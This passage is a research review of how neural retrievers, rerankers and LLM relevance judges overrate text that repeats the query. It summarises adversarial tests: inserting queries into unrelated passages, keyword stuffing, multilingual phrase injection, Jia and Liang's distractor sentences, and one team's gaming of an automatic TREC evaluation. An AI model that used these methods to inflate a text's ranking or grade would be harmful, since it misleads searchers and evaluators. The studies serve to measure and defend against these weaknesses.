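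Thirteen heads in MiniLM responded strongly to copies of a query word and more mildly to words of similar meaning. Most of them showed saturation, meaning that the first occurrence mattered far more than later ones. The model also stored something close to an IDF value for each word, and when Lu and colleagues raised that value, passages that repeated the word generally scored higher. A simple formula built from these parts had a median correlation of 0.84 with the reranker's scores across 12 datasets, compared with 0.46 for ordinary BM25. MiniLM seems to have learned a form of word matching that also counts synonyms.

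The way developers train these models may explain why. They typically show a dense retriever a query with one relevant passage $p^+$ and several others, and adjust it to reduce

$$-\log \frac{e^{s(q,p^+)}}{e^{s(q,p^+)} + \sum_i e^{s(q,p_i^-)}},$$

where $s$ is the model's score and each $p_i^-$ is a passage treated as irrelevant. Suppose the relevant passage for the basil question mentions basil and wilting, while the others concern mortgages and football. A model can get this example right by counting shared words, so it has little reason to learn what an answer looks like. Irrelevant passages about wilting basil would make the task harder. If the labels come from raters who overrate matching words, however, even those passages may teach the wrong lesson.

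How much wording the training pairs share depends partly on who writes the queries. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) uses overlap filters and paraphrasing because a language model asked to write questions about a passage may copy the passage's words. People may copy less. On QASPER, whose questions were written by people, BM25 put a correct piece of text first only 22.7% of the time.

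### Matching a name or finding the answer

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, tested whether retrievers prefer passages that match a name or passages that contain the answer. Each test used 250 questions based on facts from Wikipedia articles, with two versions of a passage for each question. They reported a $t$ statistic, which is the average difference between the retriever's scores for the two versions divided by the standard error of that difference. Values above about 2 are statistically significant. A large $t$ means that a preference is consistent, but it does not measure how far the preference would move a passage in a real ranking.

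A test of literal matching used pairs of passages that both contained the answer and differed only in the form of the name. For the question "When was Seyhun born?", one passage called the architect "Seyhun" and the other "Houshang Seyhoun". When the question used the short name, retrievers gave higher scores to passages that used it too ($t$ = 14.4 for Contriever-MSMARCO and 16.6 for Dragon+).

In the tests of position and length, both passages also contained the answer. Every retriever gave a lower score when the sentence with the answer came later in the passage. Retrievers also scored that sentence higher alone than when the rest of the article followed it, though a reader loses little when an answer comes with some background.

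A separate test compared two passages that both contained the name, with the answer removed from one. Most retrievers preferred the passage with the answer, though often less consistently than they preferred matching names or early positions. The version of Contriever not trained on labelled queries tended to prefer the passage without the answer. Its developers had trained it to match segments of the same document, which tend to share vocabulary whether or not either segment answers a question about the other.

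Fayyaz and colleagues then tested several of these preferences together. They paired a short passage that named the subject three times but gave no answer with a longer one that contained the answer between two blocks of four unrelated sentences. The best of the eight retrievers, ReasonIR-8B, chose the passage with the answer only 8.0% of the time. When the researchers added a false answer to the short passage, the retrievers preferred it every time, and language models that relied on it answered less accurately than they did with no passage at all.

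The combined test is deliberately harsh. The passage with the answer was mostly irrelevant text, so its low score reflects length and position as well as repeated names. The literal-match test is better evidence about wording, but it changed only a name. Neither test included a passage that repeats an entire question.

### Inserting the query into unrelated passages

In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) tested how inserting query text into passages affects their ranking by five embedding models, used as dense retrievers, and four rerankers. The queries came from the 2019 and 2020 TREC Deep Learning tracks. For each query, they took five random passages from MS MARCO's collection of 8.8 million and made five more out of random words. They then inserted either the full query or only its keywords, one to three times. Each retriever ranked the altered passage against the whole collection,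 and each reranker ranked it against BM25's top 100 passages.

The table shows how often the altered passage came first when the full query stood at its beginning.

| Model | Random, one copy | Random, three copies | Scrambled, one copy | Scrambled, three copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Retrievers** | | | | |
| BGE-base | 0.4% | 17.5% | 2.3% | 43.5% |
| BGE-large | 0.0% | 12.0% | 3.5% | 38.6% |
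| E5, supervised | 0.0% | 20.4% | 0.4% | 22.7% |
| E5, unsupervised | 6.8% | 14.6% | 20.4% | 47.8% |
| Arctic-base | 0.6% | 16.3% | 1.0% | 30.5% |
| **Rerankers** | | | | |
| MiniLM | 13.0% | 24.7% | 8.9% | 20.2% |
| MonoT5-base | 7.6% | 29.3% | 10.5% | 32.8% |
| MonoT5-large | 4.5% | 27.2% | 16.7% | 39.0% |
| RankT5-base | 1.9% | 15.7% | 4.5% | 23.3% |

A random passage has almost no chance of ranking first among 8.8 million, so even a rate of 12% is a large effect. With three copies of the query, random passages reached the top five 42.9% of the time for BGE-base and 61.2% for MonoT5-base.

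One copy had little effect on most retrievers, probably because the rest of the passage still dominated the vector. Three copies of a six-word query would make up about a quarter of an average passage. Rerankers responded more to a single copy. In random passages, the success rate on each of the four rerankers also rose more with the second copy than with the third. MiniLM, for example, put the altered passage first 13.0%, 21.9% and 24.7% of the time with one, two and three copies. This fits the saturation that Lu and colleagues found in the same model, although success rates don't rise in proportion to scores.

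Scrambled passages usually did better than random ones, except with MiniLM. Tamber and Lin suggest that this is because scrambled words, unlike a coherent passage, have no subject of their own to compete with the query. Keywords alone were usually less effective than the full query. With MonoT5-large, three sets of keywords put a random passage first 13.0% of the time, about half the rate for three full queries. Since both versions contained the same content words, the model must also have responded to the phrasing or the additional text.

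A copy of the query usually raised a passage's ranking most when it was placed at the beginning. With MiniLM, a random passage containing one copy ranked first 13.0% of the time when the copy was at the start, 5.6% when it was in the middle and 2.3% when it was at the end. The largest exception was unsupervised E5, with 6.8% at the start and 22.1% at the end.

Larger models were not consistently more robust. BGE-large did slightly better than BGE-base with three copies but worse with one copy in a scrambled passage. MonoT5-large did better than MonoT5-base on random passages but worse on scrambled ones. Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026), in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, found a similar pattern in three rerankers, a MiniLM model and two sizes of MonoBERT. Each had attention heads that responded more strongly to relevant passages than to irrelevant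 ones. When the irrelevant passages shared many words with the query, the two most distinctive heads in the largest model no longer stood out, while those in the smaller models were less affected.

### Adding the query to a passage on the right topic

Few honest writers put a query at the top of an unrelated text, so Tamber and Lin's most informative result for ordinary echo comes from a smaller test. They put the query at the start of the passage that a model had ranked fifth. The passage rose to first place 54.6% of the time for BGE-large and 71.1% for MonoT5-large. Its useful content stayed the same, so the test comes close to measuring the effect of overlap, though in ranks instead of scores.

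The experiment has no matched control, but another of their tests gives a rough substitute. They added a random sentence to the start of a passage that the model already ranked first, and left the original in the collection to compete with it. The altered copy came first 8.7% of the time for BGE-large and never for MonoT5-large. Extra text alone therefore can't explain why adding the query lifted fifth-ranked passages so often. Some of those passages may have already answered the question well, in which case moving them up did searchers little harm.

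The effect also varies greatly between collections. When one copy of the query was added to the start of a random passage, MonoT5-large ranked that passage first less than 5% of the time on the TREC queries, but 74.6% of the time on FiQA, a set of financial questions, and 98.9% on CLIMATE-FEVER, a set of claims about climate change. Tamber and Lin suggest that inserted queries may succeed so often on CLIMATE-FEVER because its queries are verifiable claims, but repeating a claim gives no evidence to a searcher who wants to check it. The explanation also can't cover FiQA, whose queries are mostly questions. The reranker's training on MS MARCO may have left it less able to judge text from other fields.

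### When exact matching is right

A ranker that ignored exact wording would make different mistakes. If a mechanic searches for part HX-4417, a page about HX-4471 is useless, even though it may be almost identical in meaning to the right page. BM25 handles this well because the code is rare and so has a high IDF. Exact wording also matters for dates, drug names and error messages. Even the preference for "Seyhun" over "Houshang Seyhoun" is partly reasonable, since a different spelling sometimes means a different person.

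Some systems therefore combine word matching with dense scoring. *TopoCompress* (2026), a method for shortening long texts before a language model reads them, adds a word-matching score to a dense one because dense scores may miss names, dates and words that express relationships. A weight between 0 and 1 sets the balance between the two scores. Word matching recovers exact matches, but it also adds another way for repeated query wording to raise a text's score.

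Dense retrieval is still usually the better choice. In *RARE* (2026), OpenAI's large embedding model beat BM25 by 28.2 percentage points on coverage in the top ten results for general Wikipedia text. The lead shrank to 12.1 points for legal text and 7.8 for financial text, where many passages closely resemble one another. Similar passages are hard to tell apart by their general meaning, so small differences in wording can matter more.

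### Newer retrievers and rerankers

Some evidence suggests that better retrievers depend less on shared words. *What the Query Remembers* (2026) tested searches for classical Arabic poetry and measured how closely changes in retrieval success tracked changes in word overlap. Among nine dense models, this link was weaker in the more capable ones, with a correlation of −0.73 between capability and the strength of the link. The pattern appeared in only one of the paper's two datasets, and nine models are too few to establish a trend.

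Large language models used as rerankers can even rank text lower for crude keyword stuffing. *E-GEO* (2025) tested manipulated product descriptions on five of them, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. Stuffing lowered a product's position by 1.3 to 3.4 places on average. The LLM judges in Tamber and Lin's study were also rarely misled by inserted queries. However, a stuffed product description is easy to recognize, and a single fluent sentence that restates the question might not be penalized in the same way.

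Newer retrievers may also rely on a different shortcut. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) studied eight retrievers, from older ones such as DPR to Qwen3-Embedding. It measured which answer each model rated as likely, then compared passages that differed only in the answer they named. The retrievers tended to favor passages with the likely answer, even when those passages stated the wrong relationship. A search for someone's birthplace might therefore favor a passage that names the likely city but says only that the person worked there. Such a passage can rank highly without repeating the question, so a test that checks only for shared words would miss the error.

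## Language models that grade passages for relevance

Researchers need relevance labels for passages to compare rankers or train new ones. Human assessors once supplied nearly all of these labels, but LLM judges now supply many. A judge that gives too much credit for repeated query words will favor rankers with the same fault, and the evaluation won't reveal it. Researchers have tested judges for this fault by inserting queries into passages that don't answer them. Some judges often rate these passages relevant, while others almost never do, and there is little evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

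### The scale and the prompt

An LLM judge usually takes one query and one passage and returns a grade from 0 to 3. The scale comes from TREC, where human assessors also use it. The table paraphrases the grade definitions in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) and adds a possible passage for the basil question.

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
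|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing to do with the query | An explanation of mortgage rates |
| 1 | Seems related, but contains no part of an answer | A history of basil in cooking, or an echo of the question |
| 2 | Contains at least part of an answer, but unclearly or among other material | A long article on herbs with one line about watering basil |
| 3 | Dedicated to the query, and contains at least part of an answer | A short note on why basil wilts and how to revive it |

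Many evaluation measures use only two classes, and by TREC's convention grades of 2 and 3 count as relevant while 0 and 1 do not. A passage that is on topic but only echoes the prompt deserves a 1, so a judge that gives it a 2 wrongly counts it as relevant.

Upadhyay and colleagues used UMBRELA, an open-source reproduction of the relevance judge that Microsoft built for Bing. Its prompt defines the four grades and tells the model to first consider what the searcher probably wants, then assess how well the passage matches that intent and how trustworthy it is, and finally choose a grade. The model outputs only the grade. The prompt contains no correct answer for comparison and no warning about repeated wording.

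### Why models supply the labels

A test collection consists of queries, documents and relevance labels. Anyone can use it to score a new search system by checking how highly the system ranks the relevant documents. The labels are the expensive part. At TREC in 2024, 19 teams submitted 77 sets of results for 301 queries. NIST's assessors used the traditional method to grade about 330 passages for each of 27 queries. The UMBRELA tool, running on GPT-4o, graded passages for all 301 queries and produced more than 100,000 labels. Microsoft has used language models alongside expert labellers for most of Bing's offline measurements since late 2022.

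The same labels can serve as training data. Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) point out in *UMBRELA*, the paper that introduced the tool, that retrieval systems need many relevance judgments for training as well as evaluation.

GPT-4o was more lenient than the assessors. On the 27 queries that both graded, it gave a 2 or 3 to an average of 110 passages per query, while the assessors gave those grades to 84. These averages don't show whether query words in the passages contributed to the leniency.

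### Query words in ordinary passages

*LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2024) appears to be the first systematic test of whether query words mislead LLM judges. It compared nine models available by mid-2024 from Anthropic, Cohere, Meta and OpenAI, and gave each model three prompts. The basic prompt defined the relevance scale and asked for a number. The rationale prompt asked for an explanation before the number. The utility prompt resembled Bing's and told the model to imagine using the passage in a report.

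The researchers began with 4,222 passages that NIST's assessors had already graded. Seven search systems had each placed some of these passages in their top ten. The assessors judged 33% of the passages relevant, while GPT-4 with the basic prompt judged 53% relevant. When the researchers read the disagreements, they noticed that the passages GPT-4 and other models had wrongly accepted often contained the query's words but no useful information.

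On average, the passages that GPT-4 wrongly accepted as relevant shared more words with the query than the passages it judged correctly. They contained 80% of the query's words, compared with 74% for passages it rightly accepted and 69% for those it rightly rejected.

The table gives the average share of the query's words that each group of passages contained. Together, these averages and each model's error rates show how the labels differ overall.

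| Source of the labels | Passages labelled relevant | Passages labelled non-relevant |
|---|---|---|
| NIST assessors | 73% | 73% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 77% | 69% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 76% | 71% |

In this collection, the passages that assessors labeled relevant and non-relevant shared words with the query equally often, because the search systems had already selected passages that matched it. The models still gave higher grades to passages that shared more words with the query. This doesn't prove that the shared words caused the higher grades, since those passages might also have been closer to the topic in other ways.

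### Inserting the query where it doesn't belong

To isolate the effect of the query's words, Alaofi and colleagues inserted queries into two kinds of passage. The first was 100 words drawn at random from a collection of American English, with one passage for each of 53 queries. The second was real text that both the assessors and the model under test had graded non-relevant. The researchers inserted the query either whole at a random point or word by word at separate random points. Every altered passage should have received a 0.

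With the basic prompt, GPT-4 gave a 3 to about 26% of the random passages that contained the full query, or roughly 14 of the 53. It made fewer such errors with the other two prompts or when the query's words were scattered. It graded real non-relevant text too high more often, but usually gave it a 1, which still counts as non-relevant when the grades are reduced to two classes. GPT-4o rarely graded the random passages too high. All nine models generally did worse on real text.

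The researchers didn't use a matched control, but one of their other tests comes close. They began each passage with a 12-word sentence claiming that the passage was dedicated to the query and contained the exact answer. All the larger models except Cohere's Command-R+ still gave every random passage a 0. For GPT-4, then, asserting relevance raised its grades less than copying the question did, and extra text alone can't explain the errors.

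### Agreement and resistance

Researchers usually choose a judge by how well it agrees with people. The common measure is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of passages on which the two agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Most of the larger models in Alaofi and colleagues' study reached values that human assessors reach with one another.

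Across the 27 combinations of model and prompt, those that agreed better with people, as measured by kappa, tended to have lower average error on the insertion tests (r = −0.678). But differences in agreement account for less than half of the variation in error (r² = 0.46). The basic prompt, for example, did well on agreement and badly on inserted queries.

A judge can agree closely with human graders and still mistake repeated wording for relevance, because agreement depends on which passages are in the collection. Suppose 20 of 1,000 passages repeat the query without answering it. A judge that wrongly accepts all 20 but grades the rest correctly still agrees with human graders 98% of the time.

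In *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, Mohtadi and Demartini (2026) grouped similar pairs of queries and passages from TREC and compared human and model labels within each group. The disagreements were concentrated in particular groups and often involved requests for definitions, policy questions or ambiguous queries. Mohtadi and Demartini didn't test repeated wording, but their results show that an overall average can hide these concentrations.

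Insertion tests have a flaw too, because a judge that gave every passage a 0 would pass them all. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) tested three models on Wikipedia articles from 2008 that people had already assessed. On one set of queries, GPT-4o-mini correctly rejected 81% of the highly ranked non-relevant articles but recognized only 57% of the relevant ones. Llama-3.1 8B recognized 90% of the relevant articles but rejected only 30% of the highly ranked non-relevant ones. GPT-4o-mini might therefore do well on an insertion test just because it is strict, so a fair test also has to check whether the judge gives high grades to passages that do answer the query.

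### An answer without the words, and the words without an answer

Yu and colleagues tested for both kinds of mistake with the three sentences from the goldfish example: an answer about "orange cyprinids", a list of the query's words, and the query itself. They added one sentence at a time to the start of a non-relevant passage and had a model grade the passage again. They used four small open models, Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-3-8B, with prompts based on UMBRELA's.

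Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the answers without the query's content words, and the researchers checked each one by hand. The lists of query words all came from one fixed template.

| Sentence added | Deserved grade | Grades the models gave |
|---|---|---|
| Answer without the query's words | 2 | Mostly 1 or 2, rarely 3 |
| Query's words without an answer | 0 or 1 | Gemma's resembled its grades for the answer; Qwen's mostly stayed at 0 |
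| The query itself | 0 or 1 | Gemma gave most passages a 3; Mistral and Qwen were relatively robust |

Yu and colleagues don't include Llama among the models that resisted the bare query. Gemma's result is the most troubling because the model generally graded passages that repeated the question higher than passages that answered it.

The researchers conclude that the models give too little credit to answers that don't use the query's words. This seems right for the passages that got a 1. But they also count the scarcity of 3s as evidence, even though a passage with one useful sentence followed by irrelevant text deserves a 2 under the scale's definitions. Some of the answers were also needlessly hard to understand because they used obscure terms, such as "orange cyprinid" for a goldfish. The evidence that these models overrate passages for repeating the query's words is therefore stronger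 than the evidence that they underrate answers without those words.

Length can't explain why the bare query did so well. "Do goldfish grow" has only three words, but it produced higher grades than the much longer template sentence for the same query. The models may have responded to the intact question, or the template may have lowered the grades by describing its own words as an example of word grouping. This experiment can't separate the two explanations.

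Discarding the grades that a model gave with low confidence would do little to catch these errors, judging by Yu and colleagues' tests on ordinary TREC passages. They measured confidence as the probability that each model assigned to its chosen grade. On the 2019 queries, Gemma's average was 0.987 when it correctly accepted a passage and 0.989 when it wrongly accepted one. Llama had the widest gap, with 0.908 for correct acceptances and 0.870 for wrong ones on the 2020 queries, which is still too small to be of much use.

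### Why GPT-4o was rarely fooled

Tamber and Lin, whose tests of rankers appear in the previous section, also inserted queries into passages graded by two LLM judges. Their results seem to contradict the others. GPT-4o gave a 2 or 3 to at most 1% of the altered passages in any condition, even when they contained three copies of the query or its keywords. Llama-3.1 8B was almost as resistant, with one exception. The table shows how often it gave a 2 or 3 after a single insertion.

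| Inserted text and passage | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full query, random passage | 1.4% | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Full query, scrambled words | 0.8% | 1.4% | 4.7% |
| Keywords, random passage | 2.1% | 5.4% | 0.8% |
| Keywords, scrambled words | 1.2% | 1.0% | 22.3% |

All the high grades in the 22.3% were 2s. Nobody has explained why keywords at the end of scrambled text had so much more effect than the same keywords at the start.

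Much of the contradiction disappears when the results are separated by model. The 26% result came from a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and Alaofi and colleagues also found that GPT-4o resisted random passages. But newer models aren't always harder to mislead. Gemma 3 was easily misled, even though it came out after both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Its small size doesn't seem to fully explain this, because Llama-3.1 8B is also small.

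Tamber and Lin used the same basic prompt with which GPT-4 had done worst, so a more careful prompt can't explain GPT-4o's low rates.

The type of passage matters more. Tamber and Lin's main test used random or scrambled text, which is easy to recognize as irrelevant once a judge looks past the query. Yu and colleagues used passages from TREC's pool of search results, many of which were probably on or near the right topic. Alaofi and colleagues had found that such passages caused more errors.

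GPT-4o is also less resistant to an added query when the passage is on topic. In a counterpart to their test of fifth-ranked passages, Tamber and Lin put the query at the start of passages that GPT-4o had given a 2. GPT-4o raised 46.0% of them to a 3 and lowered about 6%. As with the rankers, there was no matched control, but arbitrary text seems to lower scores. When they added a random sentence to the passages that GPT-4o had scored highest, it gave only 53.2% of them a 3. The wording of the scale may have contributed to the increases, since a 3 requires a passage to be dedicated to the query, and a passage that opens with the query looks more dedicated to it.

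The query's position could explain differences between studies of the same small model, as the table shows for Llama. But it can't explain the difference between Gemma and GPT-4o, because GPT-4o also resisted the query when Yu and colleagues put it at the start.

The scores also depended on the type of query. Llama gave a 2 or 3 to 40.2% of the scrambled passages when the inserted queries were scientific claims from the SciFact dataset, but to only 0.5% when they were ordinary search queries from TREC 2019. A judge may mistake a copied claim for an answer because, unlike a copied question, it makes a statement.

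### Irrelevant sentences in relevant passages

Tamber and Lin describe LLM judges as highly vulnerable, mainly because of a test that repeated no query words. They inserted random sentences into relevant passages, and GPT-4o still gave 97.9% of the passages a 2 or 3. The passages still contained the answer, and the scale allows a 2 for an answer surrounded by other material, so only the 3s were clearly too high.

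This failure is a tendency not to lower a passage's grade for irrelevant content. It could help someone who hides an advertisement in a useful article, but it doesn't show that repeated wording raises a grade. A judge can have either fault without the other. GPT-4o had this one but almost completely resisted queries placed in random text.

### Newer judges and reasoning

*The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* (Vo, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent direct test found, which used two open-weight models from 2025 and TREC passages. Inserting the query as an English phrase raised the false-positive rate (how often the judge overrated a passage) from 22% to 27% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 26% to 38% for Qwen3-32B. Elsewhere the paper gives the starting rates as 19% and 23%, so the true increases may be slightly larger. Both models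 therefore still show the effect, though it is much smaller than the one Yu and colleagues found in Gemma.

Vo and colleagues also inserted the query phrase in seven other languages. The Vietnamese phrase produced false-positive rates of 31% for GPT-OSS and 36% for Qwen3, about as high as in English. It shares almost no words with an English query, so these models must be responding to the question's meaning as well as its wording. A program that counts shared words would not detect the translated phrase.

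Both models can write out their reasoning before they answer, but the study didn't compare grades with and without it. Evidence from related tasks is mixed. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that reasoning made models more consistent under a range of biases on general judging tasks. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026) tested product recommendations based on web pages, some of which promoted a fake product, and found that turning reasoning on made two models easier to fool, by as much as 18 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B.

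The best evidence on how reasoning affects relevance judgments is indirect. In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) had eight rerankers label passages as relevant or not, then used the labels to score several search systems. Judges built from MonoT5 and RankLLaMA, which don't reason, tended to overestimate the quality of BM25, which ranks by matching words. Rank1, a reranker that reasons first, estimated it accurately. This would be expected if reasoning reduced the credit given for shared words. But UMBRELA, which prompts GPT-4o to print the grade without any reasoning, was also accurate, so reasoning doesn't seem to be necessary.

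Saha and colleagues conclude, contrary to Alaofi and colleagues, that query words are not strongly associated with Llama-3.1 8B's false positives. They took non-relevant articles that search systems had ranked in the top 100 and compared each article's BM25 score with the probability of relevance that the model assigned to it. The rank correlations were only 0.26 and 0.28 on the two sets of queries.

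The two findings are easier to reconcile than this suggests. Articles in the top 100 mostly match the query well, and a correlation tends to be weaker when the values vary little. BM25 also discounts repetition and adjusts for length, so it doesn't directly measure whether an article repeats the question. Still, Llama wrongly accepted about 70% of these articles, and the weak correlation suggests that shared words explain only a small part of these errors.

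Newer commercial models can be lenient too. *NormasTCU* (2026), a test collection in Brazilian Portuguese, found that GPT-5-mini overrated passages more than DeepSeek-3.2 did, but it didn't examine the role of repeated words. No published study appears to have inserted queries into passages graded by the leading commercial models of late 2026. GPT-4o's results suggest that these models would easily reject random text containing an inserted query, but they are weaker evidence that the models would correctly grade an on-topic passage that opens with the query.

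### What happens to rankings of search systems

An LLM judge, like a human rater, can overrate many passages and still rank search systems correctly. Researchers compare two rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of system pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Upadhyay and colleagues found a tau of 0.89 between the rankings from UMBRELA's labels and those from the assessors' labels, so only about 5.5% of pairs were reversed. They concluded that automatic labels could replace manual ones for ranking systems.

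Clarke and Dietz (2024) disagree in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. Poor systems are easy to tell from good ones, which raises the overall tau. Among the 20 best systems, tau was only 0.51, so about a quarter of pairs were reversed. Researchers need reliable labels in this range to show that a new system beats the best existing ones. Some of these reversals could be due to chance, since the comparison uses only 27 queries.

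Clarke had also taken part in an attempt to exploit the automatic evaluation. The team pooled the top 20 passages from each of 15 preliminary runs, graded the pool with GPT-4o and submitted the passages ranked by the model's judgments. This entry came fifth by UMBRELA's labels and 28th by the assessors'. The team didn't add query words to any passage, so the result shows the effect of a judge's errors in general, of which a bias toward repeated query words would be only one.

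BM25 selects passages that share words with the query, so a judge that favors repeated wording should overestimate it. MonoT5 and RankLLaMA did so in Meng and colleagues' study, and MonoT5 is also one of the rerankers most easily misled by queries inserted into passages. A researcher who relied on such a judge would underestimate how much a better retriever improves on BM25. However, Meng and colleagues didn't alter the wording of any passage, so the overestimate could have other causes.

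The measure also determines whether an inflated grade changes a system's score. Upadhyay and colleagues used nDCG, which gives a system more credit for higher grades and for placing them nearer the top. In one common version, a passage with grade $g$ earns $2^g - 1$ points before the adjustment for position, so a 2 earns 3 points and a 3 earns 7. If GPT-4o raises a grade from 2 to 3 because the passage opens with the query, the passage earns more than twice as many points. The score would not change under a measure that only separates relevant passages from irrelevant ones, since both grades count as relevant.

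### What happens to rankers trained on the labels

New rankers can also pick up the error if they are trained on a judge's labels, since those labels mark some irrelevant passages as relevant. In Alaofi and colleagues' data, the assessors had rejected 44% of the passages that GPT-4 called relevant with the basic prompt, and those rejected passages contained the most query words of all. Shared words were almost unrelated to relevance in the assessors' labels for that collection, but they were related to it in GPT-4's labels, so a ranker trained on GPT-4's labels could learn to rely on them.

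The error could then grow, because the new ranker would retrieve more passages that repeat the query, the judge would accept too many of them, and the next ranker would train on those labels. Alaofi and colleagues warn that mislabelled passages could harm models trained on them, but they didn't train a ranker to test this.

The labels may still do more good than harm. When Clarke and Dietz used UMBRELA's grades to reorder the results of every system in the TREC evaluation, the systems' scores on the assessors' labels consistently improved. A ranker trained to imitate those grades might also improve, even if it learned to overrate passages that echo the query. But UMBRELA's own labels couldn't be used to measure the size of the improvement. When they were used for both reordering and scoring, twelve systems scored above 0.95 on nDCG, where 1 is perfect. The same systems scored between 0.68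 and 0.72 on the assessors' labels.

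## Scoring answers and summaries

A system that writes an answer or a summary reads the request first and can repeat any of its wording, whereas most web pages were written before the query and match its exact wording partly by luck. The tools for scoring such answers and summaries include programs that pick answer sentences, LLM judges, and reference-free metrics, which automatically score a text without a human-written correct answer. The best-known tests of these tools show that many respond to superficial features. But the tests don't compare the same answer with and without a restated question, so the evidence for an overlap effect is less direct than it is for passages.

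### Datasets that select for shared words

The choice of texts to score can itself bias an evaluation toward shared words. For years, researchers tested systems that pick answer sentences on QASent, a dataset from TREC's question-answering track. Its creators kept only candidate sentences that shared at least one content word with the question. *WIKIQA* (Yang, Yih and Meek, 2015) gives an example of an answer this rule excludes. The question is how the Seminole war ended, and the answer, "Ultimately, the Spanish Crown ceded the colony to United States rule," has no content words in common with it.

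To avoid this selection, Yang and colleagues took 3,047 questions from Bing's query logs. For each, they found a Wikipedia page that searchers had clicked and used every sentence in its opening summary as a candidate answer. Crowd workers marked the sentences that answered the question. Of the correct sentences, 20.3% shared no content words with the question, so QASent's rule would have excluded them.

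The table compares methods on both datasets by mean average precision, which is 1 when every correct sentence ranks above every wrong one. Paragraph vectors are an early kind of embedding, and the neural network learned from labeled pairs of questions and sentences.

| Method | QASent | WikiQA |
|---|---|---|
| Count of shared words | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Count with more weight for rare words | 0.61 | 0.51 |
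| Paragraph vectors | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Neural network | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Neural network plus both counts | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Word counting outperformed the neural network on QASent, but the network did better on WikiQA. A researcher with only QASent, the older dataset, would have underestimated how much a model gains from looking beyond individual words.

WikiQA also has more training questions than QASent (2,118 versus 94), which helps methods that learn from examples. But the extra training data probably doesn't explain the whole reversal. The paragraph vectors were scored by similarity alone, without learning from labeled answers, and they still went from clearly worse than the weighted count on QASent to level with it on WikiQA. Shared words were still useful on WikiQA, where adding the two counts raised the network's score from 0.62 to 0.65.

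Yang and colleagues also kept questions with no correct candidate sentence, which QASent had excluded. These made up nearly two-thirds of the total. A system that always picks the best match will answer them with a wrong sentence, quite possibly one that repeats the question's wording. When systems had to decide whether any sentence answered the question and then choose one, the best F1 score was only 32%.

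### Sentences that resemble the question

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) tested whether systems could tell an answer from a sentence that only looked like one. The systems answered questions by copying words from a paragraph in SQuAD. Jia and Liang added a distracting sentence to the end of the paragraph and left the correct answer in place.

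A program drafted each distractor from the question. For "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it replaced "ABC" with a similar word, "NBC", and "domestic" with its opposite, "foreign". It then chose a false answer of a suitable type, "Central Park", and turned the altered question into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowd workers corrected the grammar, and others removed any sentence that contradicted the true answer. The finished distractor has four of the question's seven words but is about a different company and market.

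Across sixteen published systems, average F1 fell from 75% to 36% when the researchers used whichever approved sentence lowered the score most. On four of these systems, they also tried strings of ten words with no grammar or meaning. A search program picked the words that lowered the score most, either from common English words alone or from those plus the words of the question.

| Text added to the paragraph | Average F1 of four systems |
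|---|---|
| Nothing | 76% |
| One approved distractor, chosen at random | 43% |
| The most harmful approved distractor | 31% |
| Ten common words | 46% |
| Ten words, with the question's words also available | 7% |

The last two rows are close to a matched-control comparison, because the strings were equally long and came from the same kind of search. Strings of common words alone lowered the systems' scores by 30 points, and allowing the question's words as well lowered them by another 39. A wider choice of words may explain part of the second drop, but probably not all of it, because the drop is so large.

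The pattern of errors also suggests that the systems were matching words. When a distractor made a system fail, the new answer came from the distractor 96.6% of the time. One system stayed correct more often when the question was short. Changing one word removes a larger share of the overlap in a short question than in a long one. The same system also stayed correct more often when the original paragraph contained a four-word sequence from the question, which gave the true answer a good match too.

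People were much harder to distract. With one random distractor, their F1 fell from 92.6% to 89.2%.

Jia and Liang then retrained one system on paragraphs with distractors, and its score on the hardest distractors rose from 35% to 70%. But when they moved the distractor to the start of the paragraph and used different false answers, the retrained system scored only 39%, compared with 34% for the original. The retrained system seems to have learned to ignore the last sentence and a few familiar wrong answers.

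A distractor of this kind adds a claim that the question doesn't contain, so it isn't an echo. The systems also extracted answers rather than grading them. The experiment therefore shows that machines once mistook shared wording for an answer, but it doesn't measure how much credit a scorer would give for repetition. The systems were small and specialized, so their results are weak evidence of how a current language model would handle the same sentences.

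Fayyaz and colleagues found that false passages can still mislead more recent language models, but their test doesn't show whether repeated wording made those passages more convincing.

### Guessing the question from the answer

Developers of question-answering systems often have no correct answers to compare with a system's output. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) proposes metrics for this situation. They are designed for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers a question using retrieved documents. One metric, answer relevance, is meant to measure whether an answer addresses the question directly and completely.

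The metric works backwards. A language model sees the answer, without the question, and writes $n$ questions that the answer might be responding to. An embedding model then compares each generated question $q_i$ with the original question $q$, and the score is the average similarity:

$$\text{answer relevance} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(q, q_i).$$

Ragas' *answer relevance* documentation illustrates the idea with a question about where France is and what its capital is. Given the answer "France is in western Europe," the model would generate questions only about location, which would miss half of the original. If the answer also named Paris, the generated questions would match the original more closely.

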